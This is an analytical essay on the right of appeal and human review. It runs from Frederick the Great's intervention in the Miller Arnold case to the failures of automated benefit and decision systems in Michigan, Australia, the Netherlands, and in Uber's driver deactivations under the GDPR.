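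According to Rannsleben's account of the meeting, the king, in great pain from gout, sat by the fire with his feet on stools and the judgment in his hand. He addressed his questions to Friedel, who knew little about the case, and asked whether it was just to take a mill from a miller who had no water and so could not grind or earn his rent. Friedel said no, as he could hardly avoid doing, but the question assumed the fact in dispute. Frederick then asserted that Arnold could grind for only a fortnight in spring and perhaps another in late autumn.

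When the king referred to the "Berlin Tribunal", Fürst ventured that it was called the Kammergericht. Frederick dismissed him on the spot and told him that his successor already had the post. Prussian courts gave judgment in the king's name, and Frederick then accused the judges of cruelly abusing it. Three days later the Berlin newspapers printed an official record of the meeting. According to the record, even a beggar was a human being to whom the courts owed justice, and an unjust court was more dangerous than a band of thieves, since people can protect themselves against thieves.

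An aide took the three judges straight to the town prison. Frederick also ordered the arrest of Schlecker, four Küstrin judges, the president of the province and Gersdorf. He appointed a commission of inquiry but fixed the minimum sentence in advance: dismissal, a year in a fortress and compensation for the Arnolds. A criminal panel of the Kammergericht nevertheless found no fault in its colleagues' conduct. Zedlitz, the minister responsible, refused to draw up a sentence that went against his convictions. The king accepted his refusal and sentenced the judges himself on 1 January 1780.

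Frederick released a Küstrin judge who had voted for a closer inquiry into the water, and Rannsleben, whose report had set out the doubts on that point. Friedel and Graun, who had only adopted Rannsleben's conclusions, each received a year in prison, as did four others. All six served nine months. The Arnolds got back their mill and received 1,358 taler from the convicted judges, and the carp ponds disappeared.

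### The case reopened

Frederick William II succeeded his uncle in 1786, annulled the sentences and restored the judges to office. Gersdorf pressed for the case to go to the Secret Tribunal, a final court of appeal. According to Carlyle, the tribunal found that the lower courts had relied on a principle about private streams that did not apply, but that the deed of 1566 entitled Gersdorf to his pond. It also found that the evidence disproved Arnold's claim to have been harmed by a loss of water. Arnold had to return the damages, and to pay for the mill if he wanted to keep it. The new king paid the whole bill with his own money.

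Historians still disagree about whether Frederick or his courts had the facts right. The tribunal did not rule in a neutral atmosphere, because the king it sat under had begun his reign by rehabilitating Frederick's victims, which was popular in Berlin. The mill's price is weak evidence for the courts' view. Arnold had paid his father 300 taler and a provision for his old age. The mill sold for 600 at auction, and Gersdorf later resold it at a profit of 200. Few buyers would pay so much for a mill that ground for only four weeks a year. However, the last buyer, a widow named Poelchen, was probably Arnold's sister and may have been paying to keep the mill in the family.

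### How the king went wrong

Frederick had good reason to be suspicious. A landlord's own court had ruled for the landlord, and Gersdorf was the district administrator as well as a nobleman, and he had apparently acquired the mill through a front man. Frederick responded sensibly by ordering an inquiry by one outsider and one judge.

Frederick mistakenly treated their disagreement as a question of character. He told Zedlitz that soldiers went straight to the kernel of a matter, while the "goose-quill" people raised objections. But being honest did not qualify a colonel to measure a stream. Frederick could have asked a hydraulic engineer to record the flow at Arnold's wheel over a season, first with the water running to Gersdorf's ponds and then with it shut off. Instead he picked the report that matched what Arnold had told him in person. Carlyle records no audience for Gersdorf or Schmettau.

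Frederick then punished the judges for giving their honest opinion. The Kammergericht had received several sharp royal orders to give Arnold redress, but Rannsleben noted that the king had issued no formal *Machtspruch*, a ruling by sovereign power, and the judges took at face value the instruction to decide the case. *Das Machtspruchmysterium* (Ogorek 1984) uses the term more broadly, for any influence the ruling power exerts on a legal proceeding. By that definition, the king had been issuing such rulings for months. The Kammergericht could safely change the decision but not confirm it, which is the opposite of the problem with nominal review.

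Frederick could have returned the mill just as surely by ruling openly in November, and no judge would have gone to prison for misreading what he wanted. In the story of the widow's land, the caliph al-Maʾmūn at least let another official weigh the evidence. Frederick acted as investigator, appeal court and jailer, so nobody was left who could tell him he was wrong and expect him to listen.

### Who paid for the miller's appeal

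The judges were imprisoned and lost their posts, and Fürst lost the chancellorship. Gersdorf lost his ponds and had to compensate the widow Poelchen, who had bought the mill and had to give it up. Frederick never prosecuted Schmettau, but refused him help when the Oder flooded in 1783.

The damage spread to people with no connection to Arnold's case. In the days after the newspapers printed the record, as many as a hundred peasants at a time stood beneath the king's windows, holding up petitions and shouting that they had fared worse than the Arnolds. People who lost in court cited the case and appealed to Frederick directly, so the winners could no longer be sure their lawsuits were over. For some time judges struggled to assert their authority. Göse (2012), in *Friedrich der Große und die Mark Brandenburg*, treats the affair as a striking example of how the king's interventions could backfire.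 Göse adds that his accessibility to ordinary subjects had a drawback, because local officials kept a wary eye on petitioners when he toured the provinces.

Most of this harm would have occurred even if Arnold was right about the water. Judges who had ruled in good faith on the papers before them did not deserve imprisonment in a fortress, and the widow had bought the mill at a lawful sale. The case is therefore stronger evidence that granting an appeal can injure other people than that Frederick misjudged the facts. Frederick William avoided such injury by sparing the Arnolds at his own expense. The case doesn't show how often appeals injure others or rulers misjudge the facts. People remember Arnold because the king's reaction was so extreme, and a fair estimate would need a run of ordinary petitions, including those in which a royal order put something right. Few later reviewers have been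 able to imprison the officials they overrule. But many refusals protect someone, even if only the next claimant on a limited budget, and a reviewer who meets only the appellant can easily forget that person.

### Solomon of the North or a judicial catastrophe

Berlin society sided with the judges. On the morning after Chancellor Fürst's dismissal, callers' carriages crowded his street within sight of the palace. Splice Today reports that Frederick also jailed Fürst, which is hard to reconcile with these visits. Visitors brought food and drink to the prisoners, and gossips claimed that somebody had corrupted Colonel von Heucking. Opinion of Frederick was far warmer abroad. Catherine the Great sent her senate a copy of his printed statement and is said to have called him the Solomon of the North. Parisian shops displayed an engraving of Frederick's scales of justice.

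French admirers also revived an older tale about a windmill beside the palace of Sanssouci. In the tale, the king's agent hints that Frederick could take the mill, and its owner replies that there is a Kammergericht in Berlin. That miller trusted the court to protect him from the king, the reverse of Arnold's position. The Kammergericht's *Jubiläumsschrift*, a volume for its 550th anniversary, includes a chapter on the court's struggle for judicial independence whose title begins with "two millers".

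The legal historian Eberhard Schmidt called the affair a judicial catastrophe. Christoph Sowada replies that an absolute monarch had the legal power to do what Frederick did, and that the idea of independent judges was only then taking shape. He thinks the scandal helped that idea develop, and Prussia's constitution of 1850 eventually made judicial independence law. *Formalizing the Rule of Law in Prussia* (Ledford 2004) cites work by the historian David Luebke that finds weaknesses in the usual view of the case as a turning point. Events in 1792 support Luebke's doubts. The Kammergericht allowed an unorthodox pastor, Johann Heinrich Schulz, to go on preaching, but Frederick William, the king who had rehabilitated the judges in the Arnold case, dismissed Schulz the same day. The judges who had voted for Schulz lost benefits for a time.

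The effect on written law is easier to trace. In 1774 Johann von Carmer, the justice minister of Silesia, had given Frederick a plan for civil trials in which judges would investigate the facts themselves and advocates would play almost no part. The king chose to amend the existing procedure instead. Gerlach, in *Die Carmerschen Justizreformen im Herzogtum Schlesien und im Königreich Preußen*, describes the Arnold case as the king's perfect opportunity for a clean sweep, even though official figures for completed cases had been improving. Carmer took over Fürst's post and, with his assistant Carl Gottlieb Svarez, produced a new code of procedure in 1781. Svarez later led the drafting of the general Prussian code of 1794. The 1781 code required judges to establish the facts themselves, so a court hearing Arnold's complaint would have had to find out how much water reached his wheel.

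## Three automated benefit schemes where appeals failed

Michigan, Australia and the Netherlands all let people appeal benefit decisions to a human, but tens of thousands still lost money. In the 2010s, agencies in Michigan and Australia used computers to estimate what people had earned, and the people they accused had to prove the estimates wrong, sometimes years later. Prussia's code of 1781, by contrast, had made judges find out the facts for themselves. In the Netherlands the facts were often plain, but judges upheld a rule that made parents repay all their childcare benefit because of a small shortfall.

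### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency opened the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to claimants in October 2013. A 2021 federal trial court ruling, *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, describes how it worked. The state's tender had asked for software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". When the program flagged a possible overpayment, it sent questionnaires to the claimant and the employer. It then followed a logic tree, a fixed sequence of conditions that ended in a finding. The finding was fraud if the claimant did not answer in time or gave certain multiple-choice answers.

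The agency often knew only what an employer had paid someone over a quarter, and it divided that sum evenly among the weeks. Suppose a roofer earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter, lost his job and claimed benefits for the rest. The agency would count $500 in wages for each of the 13 weeks, so he would appear to have worked while claiming. CSG, a consulting firm, had recommended this method for cases where the employer did not reply and the claimant gave no credible figures. The court called the result "falsified evidence".

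The penalty for fraud could reach four times the overpayment, so an alleged overpayment of $3,000 could become a debt of $15,000 before interest. Government Technology reports that the agency collected these debts by garnishing wages and seizing tax refunds. The state had some financial reason not to examine these debts closely. Penalties and interest in its unemployment contingent fund grew from about $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and legislators took $10 million from the fund to help balance the budget.

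### A 30-day deadline and an unread inbox

The accused had five formal stages of appeal, according to *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*, a 2023 federal appeals court ruling published by FindLaw. A claimant could ask the agency to look again, then go to an administrative law judge, ask that judge for a rehearing, appeal to a state commission and finally go to court. But if nobody protested within 30 days, the finding became final.

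The questionnaire gave claimants little idea of what was at stake. It stated that "a question of eligibility and/or qualification" had come up on their claim and listed the penalties for fraud, but it did not explain what the agency suspected or warn that failing to respond would count as fraud. The agency did not follow CSG's advice to put the word "fraud" in the title and show how much the claimant might owe. After the finding, one notice explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but the fraud notice gave only the conclusion that the claimant had misled the agency or concealed information.

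Many people did not see these documents in time. Teddy Broe collected benefits in 2013, and the agency ruled against him in July 2014. It had sent its messages to an online account that he had stopped using because he was no longer claiming. According to the Michigan Supreme Court in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), he appealed in April 2015, when penalties and interest had taken the debt above $8,000. The agency seized his tax refunds in May and at first rejected his appeal as late, but it reconsidered, ruled in his favour in November and returned the money. It posted Kristen Mendyk's notices to a house she had left in 2011, where her former husband lived.

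People can also miss a deadline because a form is vague, even when it reaches them. Someone opened Patti Jo Cahoo's online account 22 times in the year before the agency found that she had committed fraud by not answering its questionnaire. Cahoo testified that she had probably seen the documents but did not know whether she had read them.

Appealing on time did not protect Grant Bauserman either. In December 2014 the agency told him he owed $19,910. He protested online, and the agency forwarded his case to the state's hearing office, which sent it back. The agency took his tax refund in June 2015 while the dispute was still open. In September, three weeks after Bauserman filed a class action, the agency read the evidence he had submitted and declared its findings "null and void". Other people waited for a judge in a backlog that peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to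 a state audit that FOX 17 (2016) reported, although the backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS started.

### How many of the findings were wrong

The best-known figure for MiDAS, an error rate of 93 per cent, comes from a review that the agency carried out with the US Department of Labor in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the reviewers looked at 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965.

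A larger review followed in 2017, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. Human involvement was therefore associated with fewer errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Investigators were still a poor safeguard, because nearly half of the fraud findings they handled were wrong.

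Together these percentages imply about 44,000 mistaken findings against people who had not appealed. The agency counted only 4,955 fraud cases from the period that had been resolved on appeal, an appeal rate of roughly 7 per cent. The share of people who tried to appeal may be a little higher, because the count may leave out appeals the agency rejected as late. Those who got a hearing usually won. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) cites the state auditor's finding that judges upheld fraud in only 8 per cent of appeals.

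Huq feared that many undeserving people would appeal and win cases they should lose. Michigan had comparatively few such people, at least among those accused by computer alone. Reviewers could correct errors well enough, but most errors never reached them.

A claimant wrongly found to have committed fraud could still owe money. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, most of the people it cleared had received benefits to which they were not entitled but had not intended to cheat. The agency's earlier *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that, in a batch of 6,872 reversals, 72 per cent of the original findings had relied on averaged quarterly wages. Averaging can produce a false overpayment as easily as a false fraud finding, which makes the agency's claim hard to accept in full.

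The agency's director, not the appeals process, ended the automated findings. Sharon Moffett-Massey switched them off in August 2015 after staff warned her that the program was finding fraud too often. Federal officials told her the following month that a computer could not make such findings, which she disputed. The state kept collecting the old debts until January 2017. Associated Press (2017) reported that a federal judge then ordered it to stop collecting from anyone accused under the system until staff had reviewed that person's case and sent a new notice.

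### Goldberg, Mathews and the limits of the constitutional standard

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops welfare payments, because a poor person may be unable to buy food or pay rent while waiting for an appeal. The state must give the recipient timely notice of its reasons and, at the hearing, let them confront hostile witnesses and present arguments and evidence orally.

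Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court set out a more flexible test for how much procedure the Constitution requires. Courts weigh three factors: (1) the private interest at stake, (2) the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, along with the likely value of any extra safeguard, and (3) the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the safeguard. Applying this test, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits without first holding an oral hearing.

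The MiDAS questionnaire clearly fails the test. Unemployed people had a great deal to lose, they could hardly answer an accusation that the agency had not explained, and rewriting a standard form would have cost very little. The district court found that the agency gained little, if anything, from leaving out its reasons, and held that the questionnaires and fraud notices were plainly inadequate. It refused to dismiss the claims against Moffett-Massey and the agency's former policy director, Stephen Geskey.

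The appeals court disagreed about the two officials. American law gives officials immunity from damages unless they break a clearly established rule. *Goldberg* concerned people whose payments were about to stop. The four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped claiming when the agency accused them, and months or years passed before it took any money. They had also received notices explaining how to appeal. The court held that no earlier case clearly covered this situation. It did not decide whether the forms were constitutional.

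The ruling makes sense as an application of immunity law, but it leaves some people who need better notice with less help from *Goldberg*. Someone accused a year after leaving the system, through an account they have no reason to open, needs better notice than someone whose weekly payment stops, who will notice at once and ask why.

The plaintiffs in the state courts did better. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their right to due process and no other adequate remedy existed. An ordinary benefits appeal could cancel a finding, but the plaintiffs complained that the agency had taken their property without a fair process. Two of the three dissenters thought only the legislature could create such a right to damages. The third, Justice Clement, would have refused damages under a test from an earlier case.

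A judge approved a $20 million settlement of the case on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared it. The state had separately promised $20.8 million in refunds after its 2017 review. The class was small partly because of the deadline for suing. A 2019 ruling had excluded everyone from whom the agency first collected money before 9 March 2015 (State of Michigan, 2022). Some people therefore missed the deadline to appeal and then the deadline to sue.

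### Australia's Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services averaged income much as Michigan did, but over a year instead of a quarter. It began its scheme, which became known as Robodebt, as a pilot in 2015 and used it to look for overpayments going back to 2010–11. The department took a person's annual income from tax office records, divided it by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight. But entitlement to benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

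In a simplified hypothetical example, a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar the recipient earns above A$100. Anna, a cleaner, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, or A$26,000 in all. She then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the remaining 13 fortnights. She receives A$6,500 in benefits and owes nothing.

| | Anna's actual record | After averaging |
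|---|---|---|
| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

Averaging cuts her entitlement by A$450 (half of A$900) in each of the 13 fortnights. To disprove the debt, she needs payslips or bank records showing when she was paid, perhaps by an employer she left five years ago. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress.

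The department wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). A larger group received demands but did not necessarily pay them. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the number of people affected by the scheme at more than 440,000.

Legal advice in 2014, before the scheme began, had warned officials that the method would not be lawful. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, raised the need for new legislation in January and February 2015. The proposal that eventually reached Cabinet did not disclose that the scheme would rely on averaging.

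### Winning an appeal without changing the scheme

People who challenged their debts could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent of the department and could replace its decision. Bill Shorten, a minister in the later Labor government and a longstanding critic of the scheme, told Parliament that in 2016 tribunal members had begun to question the legal basis for averaging (Australian Department of Social Services, *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*). In 2017 one member, Terry Carney, rejected averaging in a series of decisions.

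The department did not appeal against Carney's rulings. A royal commission later found that officials had felt free to reject his reasoning and carry on, The Canberra Times reports. An appeal would have taken the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the decisions would have become public, so not appealing kept the public from learning what the tribunal had decided and how often.

Accepting defeat in individual appeals was attractive because it limited losses to the debts that people appealed. Suppose a department issues 1,000 unlawful debts and 20 people appeal. If all 20 win and the department says nothing, it loses 20 debts and can still collect the other 980. If it contests one ruling in public and loses, it may have to cancel all 1,000.

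The department avoided a higher ruling for two years, even though its own lawyers had raised the same objection as the tribunal members who ruled against it. An agency need not rewrite a national scheme whenever one member rules against it, since members can disagree with one another, but that possibility was a good reason to seek a higher ruling.

The New Daily reported that a former manager of the department's appeals branch admitted she had not read a key decision. She told the commission that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, or fewer than three a month. Even if most of the staff had other duties, a few could have read the cases on averaging and told the people running the scheme that it kept losing them.

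*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 disputes over AI systems and finds that success was often partial or reversible. It advises challengers to treat implementing a victory as a separate stage that needs continued pressure. People appealing against a single welfare debt are badly placed to apply that pressure, because they have no case left once the tribunal cancels the debt, and they may not know that others have won on the same point.

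The department stopped raising debts on averaged income alone in November 2019, around the time the Federal Court found the practice unlawful. By then the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism for about three years, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview from Australia's financial regulator. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "crude and cruel" and linked it to at least three suicides. It made 57 recommendations, several meant to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions.

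In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. This added to A$112 million in earlier compensation and A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts, bringing the total to about A$2.4 billion including costs. The scheme's promoters had expected it to recover A$1.7 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Anna and Bauserman were in the same position as Ruth, who lost her housing allowance because of a false record. Many Dutch parents were closer to Paul, whose 41 days abroad did break the rule. They had paid a little less than their share of the childcare costs, or failed to sign a document or send a form in time. The tax office, which administered the benefit, then reclaimed all of it.

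In a 2015 case, a court in the central Netherlands ordered parents to repay €27,554 because €77.32 was outstanding. The court reasoned that any outstanding amount, however small, justified reclaiming the whole allowance. NL Times cites the case in its report on the Dutch courts' later evaluation of their own work.

The tax office used a model that gave applications a risk score and selected high-scoring ones for staff to check. For some years the score included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff also pursued parents in groups, and could treat all of a childcare agency's customers as suspects if they suspected fraud at the agency.

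Thousands of parents took the tax office to court. The courts' evaluation covered 16,753 cases from 2010 to 2019, in which parents usually represented themselves. They won 23.2 per cent, or nearly 3,900 cases. But when a case they had won went to a higher court, that court usually ruled against them, so the right to appeal often helped the government take back what parents had won. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

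These judges were human and independent, could hear from the parents, and had the time and authority to review cases properly, so a legal right to human intervention would have added little. They believed that the legislation left them no room to reduce the repayment, but in 2019 the Council of State read the same legislation differently and allowed repayment in proportion to the shortfall. The judges could therefore have reduced repayments under the existing rules, without a general power to depart from them.

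A Dutch parliamentary inquiry criticised both the law and the judges in its 2020 report, *Unprecedented injustice*. It blamed the cabinet and parliament for an "iron-clad" law that could not do justice to individual situations, and the finance ministry for running the benefit as a mass process (NL Times, 2020). The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, the Council of State apologised for having kept to a strict line for too long (DutchNews.nl, *Highest Dutch court apologises to childcare benefit scandal victims*, 2021). A second inquiry was harsher, concluding that the court had continued to approve the rule after its disastrous consequences became known (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives*, 2024).

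Judges have a serious argument for applying a rule strictly, but only if the rule is clear. A court that softens a clear rule takes over a choice that belongs to the legislature. Aristotle's test would have been useful here, because it is hard to believe that lawmakers who were shown the family with a shortfall of €77.32 would have wanted to take €27,554 from them.

### What the risk score did and what the law did

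Changing the algorithm alone would not have saved that family, though people often describe the Dutch affair as a scandal about an algorithm. If the tax office had chosen files to check by lottery, families with foreign backgrounds would have faced fewer checks and other families more. Anyone selected who had a small shortfall would still have had to repay everything.

The risk score largely determined who came under scrutiny, and the all-or-nothing repayment rule determined how much a mistake cost them. If the law had required only a proportionate repayment, the family would have lost a small sum instead of €27,554. But if the office had kept its risk score, it would still have singled people out for suspicion partly because of their nationality, which is wrong even when the check finds nothing. Staff did further harm by treating whole groups of parents as fraudsters, which neither the score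 nor the rule required.

Court appeals were badly suited to exposing the unfair selection. A judge with one file could see how much the tax office wanted back from the parents, but not how many similar families it had left alone. Aleid Wolfsen, the head of the Dutch privacy regulator, did not think this excused the Council of State. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), he argued that the court had handled so many of these cases that it should have noticed how many of the parents had dual nationality. He is right that a court with thousands of similar cases can look for a pattern, but to prove discrimination it would also need the tax office's records of the people who were not selected.

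Compensating victims has been slow and expensive. DutchNews.nl (2025) reports an estimated compensation bill of €14 billion, and more than 68,000 people have come forward as victims. By September 2024, parents had lodged about 12,000 objections to decisions within the compensation scheme, and officials had settled only 3,600 of them, according to Leiden University's *Outcry over unorthodox measures* (2024). The benefits agency's proposal to reduce the backlog with one-off payments of €5,000 angered parents and lawyers. In June 2026, NL Times (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the state had wrongly compensated some 20,000 parents.

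## The legal right to human review and the Uber drivers' case

Independent judges heard the parents in the Dutch childcare affair, who lost because of how those judges read a rule. A group of Uber drivers who went to court in Amsterdam believed instead that no human had properly considered their cases at all. Uber had closed their accounts after its software flagged them for fraud. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions this serious when a computer makes them alone, and often lets the affected person ask for a human to review them. Uber answered that its staff had examined each case before closing the account. If so, Article 22 did not apply, and the drivers had no right under it to another review.

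### Four closed accounts

Uber messaged four drivers to say it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. Three of the messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber told all four drivers that the decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, with support from a British union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange.

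Uber described a two-stage process in which software called ERAF checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged suspected fraud, and members of a risk team in Kraków then investigated. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's output, and an account was closed only if two of them agreed.

The Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber* reports that the court found meaningful human intervention because the team carried out investigations and two employees had to agree. The drivers appealed, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion about three of the four.

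### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 covers a decision only if it rests "solely" on automated processing, which includes profiling, and has a legal effect on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability. Closing a driver's account easily meets the second condition, because it ends a contract and cuts off an income. The outcome of the Uber case depended on whether the decisions were based solely on automated processing.

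An organisation may not take such a decision unless one of three exceptions applies:

1. The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
2. EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards.
3. The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide the safeguards, so someone refused a public benefit by computer may have a different route of appeal. Stricter conditions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The organisation generally has a month to answer a request, and can take two more months if the request is complex.

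If Uber could show that performing its contracts required suspending suspected fraudsters instantly, it could let software suspend a driver, but it would have to provide a human who would hear the driver's side and could lift the suspension. If no exception applies, offering an appeal afterwards does not make the automated decision lawful.

Article 15 also gives people the right to know that the organisation takes such decisions about them, and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences. Without this information, a driver accused of fraud can do little more than deny the accusation.

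The GDPR does not define how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings by the legal scholar Ljubiša Metikoš (2023), cites guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities. These require the human to make more than a symbolic gesture and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Dutch courts and regulators call this "meaningful human intervention" even when the human involvement comes before the decision.

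### What the Court of Appeal wanted to see

The Court of Appeal found that Uber had failed to explain what its Kraków staff contributed to the three decisions. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, Uber had not shown that their work was much more than a "purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. It also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side.

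The fourth driver lost. Uber stated, and nobody disputed, that it had held a personal interview with this driver before closing the account. The court thought this made it plausible enough that a human had really intervened.

Both courts heard much the same description of Uber's procedure. The District Court treated the protocol as good evidence of what had happened, while the Court of Appeal looked for evidence in the drivers' own cases that staff had followed it. The Court of Appeal's approach is safer because, even when a protocol tells staff to consider other facts, a reviewer may just glance at the flag and agree with it. A second reviewer who does the same adds no real check.

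Contact with the driver is still an imperfect sign of careful review. An investigator might clear an innocent driver by reading the trip records, without calling them. Another might hold an interview with their mind already made up, as Judge Neumann accused Colonel von Heucking of doing in the miller Arnold's case. The court used contact as evidence of real involvement, but companies would be wrong to conclude that a phone call is always enough.

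### Getting an explanation out of Uber

On the same day, the court ruled on two related sets of requests for information, one to Uber and one to its competitor Ola. The requests concerned the systems that matched passengers with drivers and set fares, and the scores that estimated the probability of fraud. WageIndicator reports that the drivers in the Ola case also asked about an "earning profile".

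The court granted most of the requests. The companies had to disclose the factors behind the automated decisions and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", and the drivers had to be able to understand the reasons. Uber and Ola objected that this would reveal trade secrets, and Uber argued that it would also help people get round its fraud controls. As Metikoš explains, the court gave these interests some weight but held that they could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give partial information. This seems a fair compromise, since Uber can tell a driver that it suspects repeated detours on particular trips without publishing the number of detours that triggers a flag.

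Uber did not comply with the order to explain. In October 2023 the District Court found that it owed two of the drivers €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a press release from the union that backed the drivers, says Uber had supplied more detail about its human review but nothing meaningful about the profiling or the factors in the decision. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to protect its business model. The penalties did not settle whether the drivers had committed fraud.

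### The fine of August 2026

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 a French human rights group complained to the French data protection regulator, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which in August 2026 fined Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them.

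The fine concerned decisions between 2018 and 2022 in which the regulator found that no human took part. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Court of Appeal had instead considered permanent closures for fraud, where Uber claimed that humans had investigated.

Uber disputes part of this account, telling Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* also reports Uber's argument that the fine was disproportionate because so few drivers were affected. In 2021, Uber deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated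 decision-making* reports that Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine. No court has yet given a final ruling.

A fine may change a company's future conduct, but it does not reimburse drivers for lost earnings. A Swiss digital-rights group that had helped the French drivers said it was preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### A human before the decision and none after it

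The fourth driver's loss shows a gap in Article 22. The article gives people a right to human intervention after a decision only if the decision was solely automated. They have no such right if a competent human with real authority took part beforehand, even if that human made a mistake. The fourth driver had a valuable chance to speak before the account closed, but Article 22 did not entitle the driver to have someone else check the interviewer's conclusion.

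Two hypothetical taxi companies use the same software, which flags 1,000 drivers for fraud, 50 of them wrongly. The first company relies on one of the exceptions and closes every account automatically. Twenty-five of the innocent drivers then ask for human intervention, and 20 get their accounts back, so 30 remain shut out. The second company has a careful investigator read every flag before closing any accounts. She clears 40 of the innocent drivers and misses 10.

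The second company wrongs fewer people, so discouraging it from using its investigator would be perverse. But its ten innocent drivers have no right to a further review under Article 22, while every driver at the first company has a right to review. Early human involvement covers people who would never appeal, and a later review can bring out evidence the investigator did not have. The ten drivers might, for example, have receipts or messages that explain the suspicious trips.

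Michigan's investigators got nearly half of their fraud findings wrong, which shows that a person involved early in the process can miss many errors. In Europe, people facing such findings would have to prove that the investigator's involvement was nominal before they could use Article 22. They could still ask the organisation to correct inaccurate data, complain to a regulator or sue on other grounds, but none of these guarantees a prompt review by someone who can change the decision.

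The gap affects explanations too, since the Court of Appeal held that the special right to information in Article 15 covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can be crucial even when a human makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request for this information even though the decision was not fully automated.

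### How courts and regulators have narrowed the gap

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan, and a bank then decided whether to lend. SCHUFA argued that it had only prepared a score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank's decision depended heavily on it. The Dutch government explained in a letter to parliament that this applies even though a human takes the final decision.

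The ruling makes it harder for organisations to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee at the end of an automated process. It also complicates review when two organisations share the work. SCHUFA can correct a score, but only the bank can grant the loan, so an applicant may need one person to look at the data and another to reconsider the refusal. Courts also have to decide how much reliance on a score is too much. A bank that rejects nearly everyone below a certain score will be an easier case than one that also considers payslips and an interview.

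In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation in a case about an Austrian woman who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A company that pleads trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

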